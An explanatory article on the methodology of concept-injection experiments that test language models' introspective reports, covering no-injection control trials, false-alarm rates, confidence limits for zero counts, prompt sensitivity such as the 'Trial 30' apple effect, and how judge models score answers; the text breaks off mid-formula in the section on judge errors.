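# Control trials and false-alarm rates in concept-injection experiments on language models

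## How a concept-injection experiment works

Concept injection tests whether a language model's statements about its own internal state depend on that state. Researchers ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and add a known pattern to the numbers inside it while it answers. Because they added the pattern themselves, they know the right answer on every trial. They would not know it if they only asked the model what it was thinking, because a model trained on many people's descriptions of their thoughts can fluently describe its own whether or not the description reflects anything inside it.

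Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set out the protocol that later experimenters have copied and adapted. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the work first came out in October 2025 with a plain-language account, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The evidence in such an experiment always comes from comparing how often the model claims to detect something when a researcher has injected a concept and when no one has.

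### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's activations, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final total into probabilities for the next token. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and keeps a list of 5,376 numbers for each token.

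Injection is possible partly because models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations, so moving one of these lists in a certain direction roughly corresponds to making it "more about bread." Each layer also adds its output to a shared total, and a researcher can add a concept's direction to that same total. The later layers receive only the sum, with nothing to mark which part came from outside.

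### Making a concept vector

Lindsey chose 50 words at random, including dust, trumpets, poetry and bread, and prompted the model with "Tell me about {word}." for each. Lindsey recorded the model's activations at a single token, the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer begins. By then the model has read the whole request and is about to write on the topic, so the activations should contain information about the topic. They also contain a lot of unrelated information, such as the fact that a user has asked for something and that an answer comes next.

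To strip that out, Lindsey put the same request to the model with 100 other words (desks, gondolas, laughter and so on), averaged the activations and subtracted the average. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, who repeated the procedure on open models, write the step as a formula:

v = h(word) − h(average)

The concept vector v is h(word) − h(average), where h(word) is the list of activations for the word at one chosen layer and h(average) is the mean list over the 100 baseline words at the same layer. In an invented example with three activations, if "bread" gives (3, 1, 5) and the baseline words average (2, 1, 1), the concept vector for bread is (1, 0, 4). The second number is 0 because that activation was the same for every word.

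For some hand-picked demonstrations, Lindsey made the vector another way, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another that differs in one respect. For example, subtracting the activations for a control passage from those for a passage in capital letters gives an "all caps" vector. Lindsey used the word-based method for the trials that went into the statistics because it is easier to repeat across many concepts and models.

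Researchers check that the vector stands for the word mainly by adding it strongly and seeing whether the model's text drifts towards the word. Anthropic concedes that researchers can't be certain the vector represents exactly the intended concept in the model, but says that models' correct naming of a variety of concepts suggests the match is at least approximate.

### Adding the vector

The injection itself is one line of arithmetic. At one layer, the researcher replaces the activations h:

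h → h + αv

The number α is the injection strength. In the toy example, an α of 2 turns activations of (0, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 9). Layers below the chosen one run as usual, and every layer above it receives the altered activations. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced throughout each model, always injecting the vector at the layer it came from. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way up, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well.

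Because α multiplies the concept vector, a long vector shifts the activations further than a short one at the same strength. The vectors Macar and colleagues extracted from Gemma3-27B varied in length, with a mean of 4,664 and a spread of 982.

Useful trials come from a middle range of injection strengths. The model typically reports nothing when the injection is weak, while a strong injection causes what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the model talks about the concept instead of addressing the question. For example, injecting "vegetables" at high strength produced the remark that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, the output is often garbled.

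The injection starts at the blank line just before "Trial 1" in the last message of the prompt and continues on every later token, including those the model writes. So the model processes the description of the experiment without the injection, but reads the question and writes its answer under it. The injected vector pushes the model toward writing the concept word, and once the word appears where it doesn't fit, the model can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one case, with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then used the word where it made no sense, then reversed its denial. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed detection before mentioning the concept.

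### The prompt and two answers

In the first message, the writer introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the internal workings of models. They claim to have access to the model's internals and to be able to inject patterns, which they call "thoughts", into its mind. They add that half of the trials will include an injected thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. The model's reply, "Ok.", is scripted. In the second message, the writer starts the trial by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

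A yes-or-no question helps distinguish detecting an injection from merely being influenced by it. If the question were "What are you thinking about?", a model under a bread injection could begin "I am thinking about" and then say "bread" because the injection favours that word, without having detected the injection. A bread vector doesn't favour the word "yes", so for a model to answer yes under injection and no without it, some part of its computation has to respond to the presence of the disturbance, in addition to the concept's effect on the next word. Macar and colleagues concentrate on detection for this reason, noting that it is unsurprising for a model to say "bread" when someone adds a bread direction near the end of the model.

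Later experiments have kept most of this wording. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) keeps almost all of the prompt's introduction but asks the model to begin its answer with 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the prompt for models that take both images and text, includes an image in every trial, and specifies a fixed answer format.

On a trial with no injection, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting an injected thought and added that its processing felt normal. With the "constellations" vector at strength 2, it answered "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and named constellations, mentioning Orion and the Big Dipper. It also described the thought as something someone had just switched on in its mind. Lindsey warns against reading much into such descriptions. The experiment can test whether the model correctly reported an injection and identified the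 concept, but the model may be inventing the rest because the prompt encourages it.

### The four outcomes

Leaving aside the name of the concept, every trial ends in one of four ways.

| | Model claims to detect an injection | Model makes no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers injected a concept | Hit | Miss |
| Researchers injected nothing | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of injection trials. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of no-injection trials. In no-injection trials, the prompt and scoring are the same, but the researchers add nothing to the model's activations. Many papers call these rates the "true positive rate" and the "false positive rate". Each rate is calculated from only one kind of trial, so running more trials of that kind makes its estimate more precise without changing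 the other.

Identification means naming the injected concept correctly, and it is separate from detection. A model that answers yes under a "bread" injection but names milk has scored a hit and failed at identification. Under an "ocean" injection, one answer denied any injected thought and then said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". That trial counts as a miss because of the denial, even though the concept clearly reached the text.

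### The result for Claude Opus 4.1

Lindsey's results depend heavily on how developers trained each model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that, in which developers shape the model's manner and limits as an assistant. A base model has had only pretraining. A production model is the version a company releases to users after full post-training. A helpful-only variant starts from the same base model as a production model, but its developers post-trained it to avoid refusing requests, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty.

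With the injection layer and strength that worked best for it, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other production models did worse. Lindsey reports no false alarms for the production models in 100 trials without an injection, but some helpful-only variants and most base models claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none.

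The 20% figure counts only coherent answers that claimed detection first and then named the right concept, so the plain hit rate, which counts every yes, must be at least as high. The figure is also the best value from a search over layers and strengths. Each combination had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, with a standard error close to six percentage points. Picking the best of many noisy values also tends to inflate the result somewhat. The success rate was modest, but the surprising finding, which drew other researchers to the experiment, was that the successes came with no false alarms.

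### Why a "yes" alone proves nothing

A model that answers yes to every question about injected thoughts has a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so its answers don't indicate whether a thought was injected. The answers of a model that says yes at random on a fifth of all trials are equally uninformative, yet that model would match the 20% figure for Claude Opus 4.1 if one counted only the yeses on injection trials.

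A little probability makes the point exact. If half of the trials contain an injection, the chance that a given yes came from an injection trial is

hit rate ÷ (hit rate + false-alarm rate)

Suppose a concept is injected in half of the trials. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 20%, a yes from the model leaves the chance of an injection at 50%. If the hit rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a yes raises that chance to about 95%. A yes can therefore be strong evidence even if the model rarely says yes, and it can be almost no evidence even if the hit rate is 90%, because the false-alarm rate may be nearly as high.

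Correct naming does not show that a model detected the injection. A blind guess would seldom hit on "constellations", but the injection supplies the word. If a model always began with "yes" and the injected vector steered the rest of the sentence, the model would appear to notice and name the concept on trial after trial. Lindsey similarly concedes that once a model has said that it detects something, it is not surprising that it goes on to talk about the concept. The evidence for detection therefore depends on the first word of the answer, and only no-injection trials can show how often the model says "yes" when there is nothing to detect.

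Macar and colleagues measured a real pair of this kind using Gemma3-27B. The base model had a slightly higher hit rate, claiming detection on about 40% of injection trials, compared with about 38% for the post-trained model. But on trials with no injection, the base model claimed detection 42% of the time, while the post-trained model never did.

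## Building trials in which nothing is injected

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that post-trained Gemma3-27B never claimed a detection without an injection, a finding that depends on the paper's no-injection trials. Injection trials differ from one another almost entirely in the vector, so leaving it out reduces them to a single prompt. A model that answers "no" to that prompt a hundred times may still answer "yes" to a slightly different one.

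### What has to match

Comparing a hit rate with a false-alarm rate makes sense only if the injection is the only difference between the two kinds of trial. The standard prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought, which may make it more or less likely to say yes, so the no-injection trials need the same prompt. A false-alarm rate measured with one prompt can't serve as the baseline for a different one. Claude Opus 4.1 raised no false alarms on the standard prompt, but it answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection when Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" and didn't mention injections.

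The proportion of control trials announced to the model doesn't have to match the real one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told Qwen that half of the trials were controls, but ran 61,575 trials with an injection and 30 without. Each trial is a fresh conversation, so the model can't see the real proportion, and the imbalance affects only the precision of the detection and false-alarm rates.

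Control and injection trials should also have the same turns. Both include the scripted "Ok.", and both start a new conversation, because a model that could read its earlier answers might stick to them. Answer length should match too. Lindsey sampled 100 tokens per trial, and a higher limit on injection trials would leave more room for a late reversal like the one in the "amphitheaters" example.

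Sampling temperature is easier to overlook. At each step a model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature sets how strongly sampling favours the most likely ones. At a temperature of 1, tokens are drawn with the model's own probabilities. At 0, the most likely token is always chosen, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer every time. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1 and with no injection, a model would begin with "yes" 2% of the time and "no" the other 98%. At 0.7, the "yes" rate for the same model falls to about 0.4%. Lindsey sampled at 1, as did Macar and colleagues. Lederman and Mahowald sampled at 0.7, which makes a false-alarm rate of zero somewhat easier to obtain.

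The grading prompt shouldn't reveal to the judge model whether a concept was injected. Macar and colleagues gave their detection judge only the question and the answer, which works equally well for trials with and without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald's grading prompt has a line for the target concept. A no-injection trial has no target, so leaving that line blank would reveal that nothing was injected.

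### One conversation, many repeats

Lindsey injected 50 concepts in the main experiment, Macar and colleagues 500, and Lederman and Mahowald 821. Each concept changes the model's activations in its own way, so the injection trials cover a wide range of internal states. The no-injection trials lack this variety, and they don't differ by layer or strength either, because no vector is added. Lederman and Mahowald tried 15 layers and 5 strengths on Qwen, and a single set of 30 no-injection trials can serve as the baseline for all 75 combinations. This is legitimate and saves trials, but if those 30 trials missed a real tendency to say yes, the error affects all 75 comparisons.

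Control trials can have different concept labels and still be identical. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, the first version of a paper later revised with David Africa, Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to report injections. Rivera ran one no-injection trial for each of 60 concepts, 40 from the training set and 20 new to the model. Without an injection, the concept is only a name in the researcher's records. "Volcano" appears in neither the prompt nor the activations, so the volcano control and the origami control are the same trial unless the wording of the question also changes.

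Rivera reports that training on a single prompt leads the model to respond to the prompt's text rather than to its internal state. Rivera therefore used five wordings during training, from "Do you detect an injected thought?" to "Introspection check: Report any anomalies." Half of the training examples contained no injection and called for a denial. These used the same five wordings, so the wording alone couldn't predict the right answer.

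If the prompt never changes, answers vary only because tokens are drawn at random, and the sampling settings can remove most of that variation. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws. Lederman and Mahowald used one seed for all their injection trials but varied it for the no-injection trials, where the same seed and prompt would have produced the same answer every time. They also sampled with a "top-p" of 0.8, so at each step the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80% and discards the rest.

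Suppose a model choosing between "yes" and "no" would say "yes" 25% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 that falls to about 17%, and the top-p rule then discards "yes" altogether, so all thirty seeds would produce a denial. The cut-off is less absolute with real answers, which can open in other ways or make a claim later in the sentence. The injection trials also used the same rule, so the comparison remains fair. But varying the seed under these settings probably adds much less evidence than 30 or 50 trials would suggest.

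### "Trial 30" and the apples

Macar and colleagues varied the trial number in the prompt, running the numbers 1 to 10 for each concept, with ten samples of each number. The number is only text, and a conversation headed "Trial 7" contains no earlier trials. They report a false-alarm rate of 0% for this range, but they found that certain numbers outside it systematically lead the model to make false claims. For example, the model reliably claims to detect apples when the prompt says "Trial 30".

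So changing one number in the prompt can take the model from never claiming a detection to claiming one reliably. Macar and colleagues don't explain why. The word "apples" may be a clue, because it also turns up in other studies. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen claimed a detection under injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Lindsey found that "apple" and "elephant" were the most common words when a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4 claimed a detection without an injection. Some models seem to say "apple" when something leads them to claim a detection but they have no concept to name.

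The standard prompt doesn't appear to make "apple" a likely answer by itself. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the probability that Qwen gave to "apple" at each layer on the ordinary "Trial 1" prompt without an injection, and it never exceeded 0.014%. The number 30 may make Gemma3-27B more likely to answer yes, and the mention of apples may follow from that answer. Or the number may first make the model more likely to produce "apple", as in a school arithmetic problem, and this may lead it to claim a detection. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is right.

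The trial number has a milder effect on injection trials. Macar and colleagues found that detection rates rise slightly with larger numbers, but the ranking of concepts by detection rate stays much the same (the average rank correlation between trial numbers is 0.88). Conclusions about which concepts the model detects therefore hold when the number changes. The false-alarm rate doesn't always stay at zero, so anyone who quotes a zero rate should also give the range of prompts it covers.

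### A concept word in plain sight

Lederman and Mahowald also tried a larger change than altering a numeral. They replaced the scripted "Ok." with the concept word, so that the model appears to have answered an explanation of injected thoughts with the single word "Blood." The concept word is then in the text even when nothing is injected, so the no-injection trials can differ by concept.

The word is also a false lead, because a model that answered by searching the conversation for something odd would have good reason to say yes. Qwen and Llama both still had a false-alarm rate of 0%. This is decent evidence that they don't claim an injection just because the text is strange, although a modest rise in the chance of a yes might not have shown up under the sampling settings above.

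On injection trials, having the concept word in view did raise detection at some layers. Qwen's rate at layer 75 rose from 22.7% to 34.1%, and Llama's at layer 40 rose from 28.7% to 36.5%. Correct naming rose more, as one would expect when the answer is visible in the conversation. It went from 6.1% to 23.8% for Qwen at layer 35, and from 8.1% to 17.4% for Llama at layer 40. But at layer 85, Qwen's detection rate fell from 3.6% to 1.6%.

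One explanation is that the visible word makes a model slightly more likely to say yes, and that this matters only when an injection has already brought the model close to saying yes. The absence of false alarms on the no-injection trials doesn't rule that out. If the chance of a false alarm rose from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, a few dozen trials would almost certainly show none at either rate.

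### Running each item both ways

In a paired design, the researcher runs each test item once with the intervention and once without it. The model answers yes to some items regardless of the intervention, and pairing reveals them because the answer is yes in both runs.

Testing each item both with and without the injection makes it easier to tell a real effect from luck. Suppose a model says yes to 10 of 50 items without the injection, and to those same 10 plus 7 others with it. If the totals of 10 and 17 came from two unrelated sets of items, the difference could easily be luck. But in a paired design the researcher can see that 7 items changed from no to yes and none changed the other way. If the injection did nothing, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance that all 7 would go from no to yes would be 1 in 128.

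Pairing injected trials with controls doesn't help with the standard detection prompt, because its items differ only in the injected concept. Without the injection, nothing distinguishes one item from another, as with Rivera's 60 controls. Pairing becomes useful when the text itself varies between items, such as when each has a different sentence, question or concept word in place of "Ok." A later section describes a battery of test items built this way.

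### When the question comes afterwards

Experiments that ask the model about an earlier moment need a different kind of control. In one by Lindsey, the model reads an unrelated sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researcher writes its reply, for example "bread". The next message asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models typically say it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 said so less often when Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply.

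Lindsey tested 50 pairs of a sentence and a forced word under three conditions: no injection, injection of the matching concept, and injection of a random other word. Since any disturbance might have changed the answers, the random-word condition helps show that the match between the injected concept and the forced word matters.

All three conditions contain a forced word, including the one without an injection. The model is right when it calls that word an accident, so this answer isn't a false alarm. To learn how often the model disowns words it chose, a researcher would have to let it reply freely, inject nothing, leave the reply unchanged, and then ask the same question. If the researcher put in a sensible-looking word instead, "it was an accident" would still be true, and correct answers would be counted as false alarms. A reply written under an earlier injection would also be unsuitable,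 because the intervention did happen and may have left traces in the text.

Those traces also complicate the injection trials. If the model wrote its reply under an injection and the question comes later, the model can reread the reply and infer that something went wrong. To measure how often it infers this from the text alone, a researcher can paste the altered reply into a new conversation, with no injection, and ask the same question. Trials with the model's own unaltered reply are still needed to measure the false-alarm rate.

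### How much a zero rules out

If a model's true false-alarm rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. At a true rate of 5%, 30 trials will produce no false alarms 21% of the time, so a result of zero does not rule out that rate.

The exact binomial interval turns this into a limit. Its upper end is the rate at which a zero would occur only 2.5% of the time:

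(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.025, so f = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The figure is 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval allows that much error on each side. The lower limit is 0. Beyond a few dozen trials, the upper limit is close to 3.7 divided by the number of trials, so halving it takes about twice as many trials.

| No-injection trials, with no false alarms | Upper limit of the 95% interval | Where the number of trials comes from |
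|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | Macar and colleagues, trials per setting in a comparison of five models |
| 30 | 11.6% | Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B |
| 50 | 7.1% | Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 60 | 6.0% | Rivera, DeepSeek-7B after training |
| 100 | 3.6% | Lindsey, production Claude models |

The 10 in the first row is the number of trials and does not mean that zero false alarms were reported. In that comparison, Macar and colleagues ran 500 injection trials and 10 no-injection trials at each layer and strength. They estimated detection from how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" as its next token. This avoids sampling noise, but ten trials still cover at most ten versions of the prompt.

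These limits matter most where the hit rate is low. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at layer 30 and 3.6% at layer 80. The controls are enough to support the layer 30 result, which is far above the 11.6% upper limit on the false-alarm rate. But a model with a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would produce no false alarms in 30 trials about one time in three, so the controls can't establish that injections at layer 80 had any effect on the model's claims. Lederman and Mahowald report that the detection rates across layers are significantly above zero, but their test treats the false-alarm rate as exactly zero, which 30 trials without a false alarm can't establish.

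Rivera found 4 false alarms in 60 trials before training and none in 60 afterwards. If training had no effect on false alarms, all four would fall in the trials before training about 6% of the time, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive. The rise in detection, from 1.2% of injection trials to 95%, is far too large to be due to chance.

Lindsey reports that "for all production models, we observed 0 false positives over 100 trials", which could mean 100 trials for each of the nine models or 100 in total, and the appendix on the protocol doesn't settle which. With 100 trials each, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.1's false-alarm rate is 3.6%. If we take its 20% success rate as a cautious estimate of its hit rate, and half the trials include an injection, a yes would mean at least an 85% chance that a concept had been injected. With 100 trials in total, each model had about 11, which raises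 the upper limit to 28.5% and lowers that minimum chance to 41%. The first reading seems more natural, but the number of trials for any single model remains uncertain.

To claim a false-alarm rate below 1%, a researcher needs about 370 control trials without a false alarm. Calculating d′, a standard measure of sensitivity, from a rate of exactly zero also requires an adjustment, and a later section explains the options.

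### Why repeats count for less

All of these limits assume independent trials. Repeats of one prompt are independent only in the sense that each answer is a fresh random draw. A hundred repeats show how often the model answers yes to that exact prompt, but they are much weaker evidence about other prompts, because any peculiarity of that prompt can affect all 100 answers.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. They measure how alike the answers within a cluster are by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers from the same cluster are no more alike than answers from different clusters, and 1 if all the answers in a cluster agree and only the clusters differ. With m trials in each cluster, n trials are worth roughly

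n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 100 no-injection trials made up of ten trial numbers with ten samples each. If ρ is 0, they are worth 100 trials and the upper limit is 3.6%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 18 and the limit is about 18%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 10 and the limit is 30.8%.

If every answer is "no", ρ can't be estimated, because the answers agree as much across trial numbers as within them. The "Trial 30" finding suggests that ρ is high for Gemma3-27B, because the numbers 1 to 10 never trigger a claim while 30 reliably does. Suppose that 3 of the numbers from 1 to 100 always trigger a claim and the rest never do. The average false-alarm rate is then 3%, but a researcher who picks ten of the numbers at random will miss all three 73% of the time and report 0%, however many samples they take of each number. The 30.8% limit doesn't strictly extend to numbers above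 10, because the numbers 1 to 10 weren't picked at random.

Injection trials also cluster, by concept, but their clustering is visible in the data. Macar and colleagues found an average detection rate of 38.2%, yet 63 of their 500 concepts went undetected in all 100 trials and 55 were detected in at least 90% of trials. If every concept had the average rate, it would be almost impossible for even one to go undetected in all 100 trials. The precision of the hit rate therefore depends much more on the number of concepts (500) than on the number of trials (50,000).

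Taking more samples of the same few prompts doesn't solve the problem for no-injection trials. Ten samples from each of ten trial numbers take as much compute as one sample from each of 100 different wordings. If those wordings were a fair sample of the prompts researchers might use, 100 denials would justify the 3.6% limit for such prompts in general.

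## Scoring answers as hits and false alarms

Models answer the detection question in free text, so their answers must be sorted into claims and denials before a hit rate can be calculated. Judge models do most of this sorting, using prompts that define what counts as a "yes". That definition differs between papers, and sometimes between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same paper.

### One answer under three judges

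Take the "amphitheaters" answer from Claude Opus 4.1, in which the model denied detecting anything, used the word and then reversed its denial.

Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and set four requirements for a success. The model must answer affirmatively, name the right concept, claim detection before it mentions the concept, and stay coherent. One judge prompt checks coherence, and a second checks the other three requirements. The second prompt lists answers to reject, including one that denies any injected thought, mentions the word and then says "Oh wait". The amphitheaters answer follows the same pattern, so it fails.

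Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with separate prompts for detection and for detection plus identification. Under the detection prompt, the judge decides whether the model claimed to notice an unusual or injected thought, and whether the answer is coherent. This prompt doesn't mention the concept, so it can't have a rule about order. The judge has to mark an affirmation YES and a denial NO, and the amphitheaters answer contains both. The judge would probably go by the final statement and record a hit. The other prompt repeats Lindsey's rule about order almost word for word, so the same answer fails under it.

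Lederman and Mahowald had Claude 3 Haiku code each answer for coherence, for whether it claims detection, and for whether the concept it names is correct, wrong or too vague to tell. Separately from these three codes, the judge notes whether the claim or the concept came first. One example in their prompt is "algorithms...wait, I think that's the injected thought!", which the judge should mark as a detection claim with the correct concept. The amphitheaters answer would probably be marked the same way.

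| | Lindsey | Macar and colleagues | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim comes only after the concept word | Failure | Can count as detection, but not as detection plus identification | Counts as detection |
| Claim names the wrong concept | Failure | Counts as detection | Counts as detection |
| Answer is garbled | Failure | Counts as no detection | Left out of the rate |

Hedged answers are also hard to score. Under a "secrecy" injection, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something that "might be an injected thought" and added that it was uncertain. Lederman and Mahowald's prompt has a category for uncertain claims. Lindsey's judge can only output YES or NO, and its prompt lists "I think I detect an injected thought about..." as acceptable, so a tentative claim can pass. Two of the five successful answers that Lindsey prints as examples are hedged, so the way such answers are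 scored could noticeably change the hit rate.

### Different rules for hits and false alarms

Researchers who require the model to name the concept correctly on injection trials can't apply that rule to control trials, because no concept was injected. They have to score the controls by whether the model claimed to detect anything.

Lindsey summarises each model with a net score, which is the rate at which it correctly names the injected concept on injection trials minus the rate at which it claims to detect any concept on no-injection trials. Any detection claim on a control trial therefore lowers the score, whereas a claim on an injection trial raises it only if the model names the right concept.

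In results from Macar and colleagues, the size of the improvement depends heavily on which claims count as hits. At injection strength 2, Gemma3-27B claimed detection on 10.8% of injection trials and both claimed detection and named the concept on 4.6%, with no false alarms. After they removed an internal direction linked to refusing requests, detection claims rose to 63.8%, claims that also named the concept rose to 24.1%, and false alarms rose to 7.3%. If every detection claim on an injection trial counts as a hit, the gap between hits and false alarms grows from 10.8 to 56.5 points. Lindsey's net score, which counts a hit only when the model also names the concept, would grow from 4.6 to 16.8 points.

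The strict rule counts every claim on a control trial as a false alarm, which prevents steered answers from being mistaken for detection. Suppose a model says yes on 40% of all trials, whether or not a concept was injected, and the injected vector steers half of its yes answers to the right word. The model then names the right concept on 20% of injection trials. If false alarms counted only when the model named the concept listed for that control trial, there would be almost none, and the model would seem to detect injections. The strict rule instead gives 20 − 40 = −20 points. The correct detection score is 0, which a researcher gets by counting every claim on both injection and control trials.

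A positive net score is solid evidence that a model detects injections, apart from sampling error, because the plain hit rate can't be lower than the rate of correct naming. A score of zero or below is much weaker evidence that a model can't detect them. Lindsey found that no base model scored above zero, but a base model that detected injections and named them badly could also score that low. Macar and colleagues counted every claim of detection in both injection and control trials and found a gap of −2.7 points for the Gemma3-27B base model, which supports Lindsey's conclusion for that model.

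Both papers call their score "true positive rate minus false positive rate", but only Lindsey's version requires the model to identify the right concept, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

### What to do with garbled answers

Strong injections garble some answers. A post-trained model rarely produces garbled text when nothing is injected, so the rule for scoring garbled answers mostly affects the hit rate. Here are 100 invented trials with an injection and 100 without.

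| | 100 injection trials | 100 no-injection trials |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent "yes" | 28 | 35 |
| Coherent "no" | 42 | 65 |
| Garbled | 30 | 0 |
| Rate if garbled answers count as "no" | 28 ÷ 100 = 28% | 35% |
| Rate if garbled answers are dropped | 28 ÷ 70 = 40% | 35% |

Counting garbled answers as "no" puts the hit rate 7 points below the false-alarm rate, and dropping them puts it 5 points above. The first rule assumes that the model would have denied every injection that garbled its answer. The second assumes that it would have claimed detection as often as it did on the other trials, which is doubtful if the injections that garble the text are also the easiest to notice. Without either assumption, the hit rate could be anywhere from 28% to 58%, so it is safest to publish the counts of "yes", "no" and garbled answers.

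Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers. They sensibly keep answers in which the model denies having thoughts at all, since these are coherent refusals to claim detection and excluding them would raise the hit rate. But they accept an injection strength if at least 5% of answers at every layer are coherent. With 821 concepts, the detection rate for one layer and strength could be based on only about 41 answers.

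Invalid answers can be more common on either injection or control trials, depending on the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports them in a separate column. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", 9.7% of its answers were invalid on injection trials and 5.4% on control trials. Dropping the invalid answers raises the hit rate from 35.8% to 39.6% and the false-alarm rate from 19.6% to 20.7%, which widens the gap between them by about 3 percentage points. When the prompt also offered "prompt manipulation" as an option, 4.7% of answers were invalid on injection trials and 11.6% on control trials.

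Macar and colleagues found that some models had a hit rate below their false-alarm rate, which the scoring of garbled answers may partly explain. The gap was −2.7 percentage points for the Gemma3-27B base model and −11.5 for a version of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, after only the first stage of post-training. They instructed the judge, in the detection prompt, to mark garbled answers NO. If injection garbled a share g of a model's answers but had no effect on what it claimed in the rest, the measured gap would be −g times the false-alarm rate. The Gemma base model had a false-alarm rate of 42.3%, so garbled answers on about 6% of injection trials would be enough to produce its gap.

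The paper doesn't offer that explanation, which is inferred from the wording of the prompt. To explain the larger gap for OLMo, garbling would have to affect many more injection trials, about 23% if the false-alarm rate were 50%. An injection might also make a coherent "no" more likely. Recomputing the gap without the garbled answers would help separate the two explanations.

### What models name when they are wrong

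The helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4 often named "apple" and "elephant" on false alarms. It also named "umbrella", "carousel", "vacation" and the colour "blue", and Lindsey saw no clear pattern. Lederman and Mahowald found that "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong identifications on injection trials, but only 21.3% of Llama's. Qwen's second most common wrong answer was "dog", at 6.0%.

"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". This can't fully explain the wrong guesses of "apple", because Llama gave it a probability of just 0.01% on "Name a word" and still named it more than any other wrong concept. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

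These habits determine how often a model would name the right concept by luck. If a model's guesses don't depend on the injection, its chance of being right is

guessing rate = Σ p(c) × q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of injection trials that use concept c, q(c) is the share of guesses that name it, and the sum runs over the concepts. If every concept is equally common, the guessing rate can't exceed 1 divided by the number of concepts. That is 2% for Lindsey's 50 concepts and 0.12% for Lederman and Mahowald's 821. "Apple" is on neither list, so a model that always guessed it would never get an exact match. But "apple" is one of the 32 concepts in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where the same model would be right on every apple trial.

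A lenient judge makes a guess more likely to be scored as correct. Lederman and Mahowald instruct their judge to be "VERY lenient" and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "animal" for deer. About two dozen of their 821 concepts are foods. If the judge accepted "apple" for all of them, a model that always answered "apple" would be scored as correct nearly 3% of the time. They concede that the judge is sometimes too permissive, and for one later experiment they searched the answers for the exact word instead.

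Even 3% is far below the measured rates. With injections at layer 30, Llama claimed detection on 31.7% of usable trials and named the concept correctly on 12.9%, so about two in five claims had the right name. That is too many to be luck, but the injection could have produced the correct names by steering the model towards the injected word. We therefore still can't tell from the score whether the injection caused the "yes".

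A wrong name doesn't show that the model failed to detect the injection either. If Qwen answers "apple" under a volcano injection, it may have detected a disturbance and supplied a stock word, or it may have answered yes for an unrelated reason. Lederman and Mahowald favour the first explanation in general, and argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. If they are right, requiring the correct name excludes real detections. Stock words also appear in false alarms, so the name in a single answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

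Answer length also affects this score. In a follow-up with Qwen, wrong names appeared about 12 words in on average, while correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. A tight limit on answer length would cut off more correct names than wrong ones but leave most detection claims intact.

### When the judge makes a mistake

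A judge can turn a denial into a claim or miss a real claim. If f is the true false-alarm rate, e is the share of denials that the judge marks YES, and m is the share of claims that it marks NO, then

measured false-alarm rate = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)e

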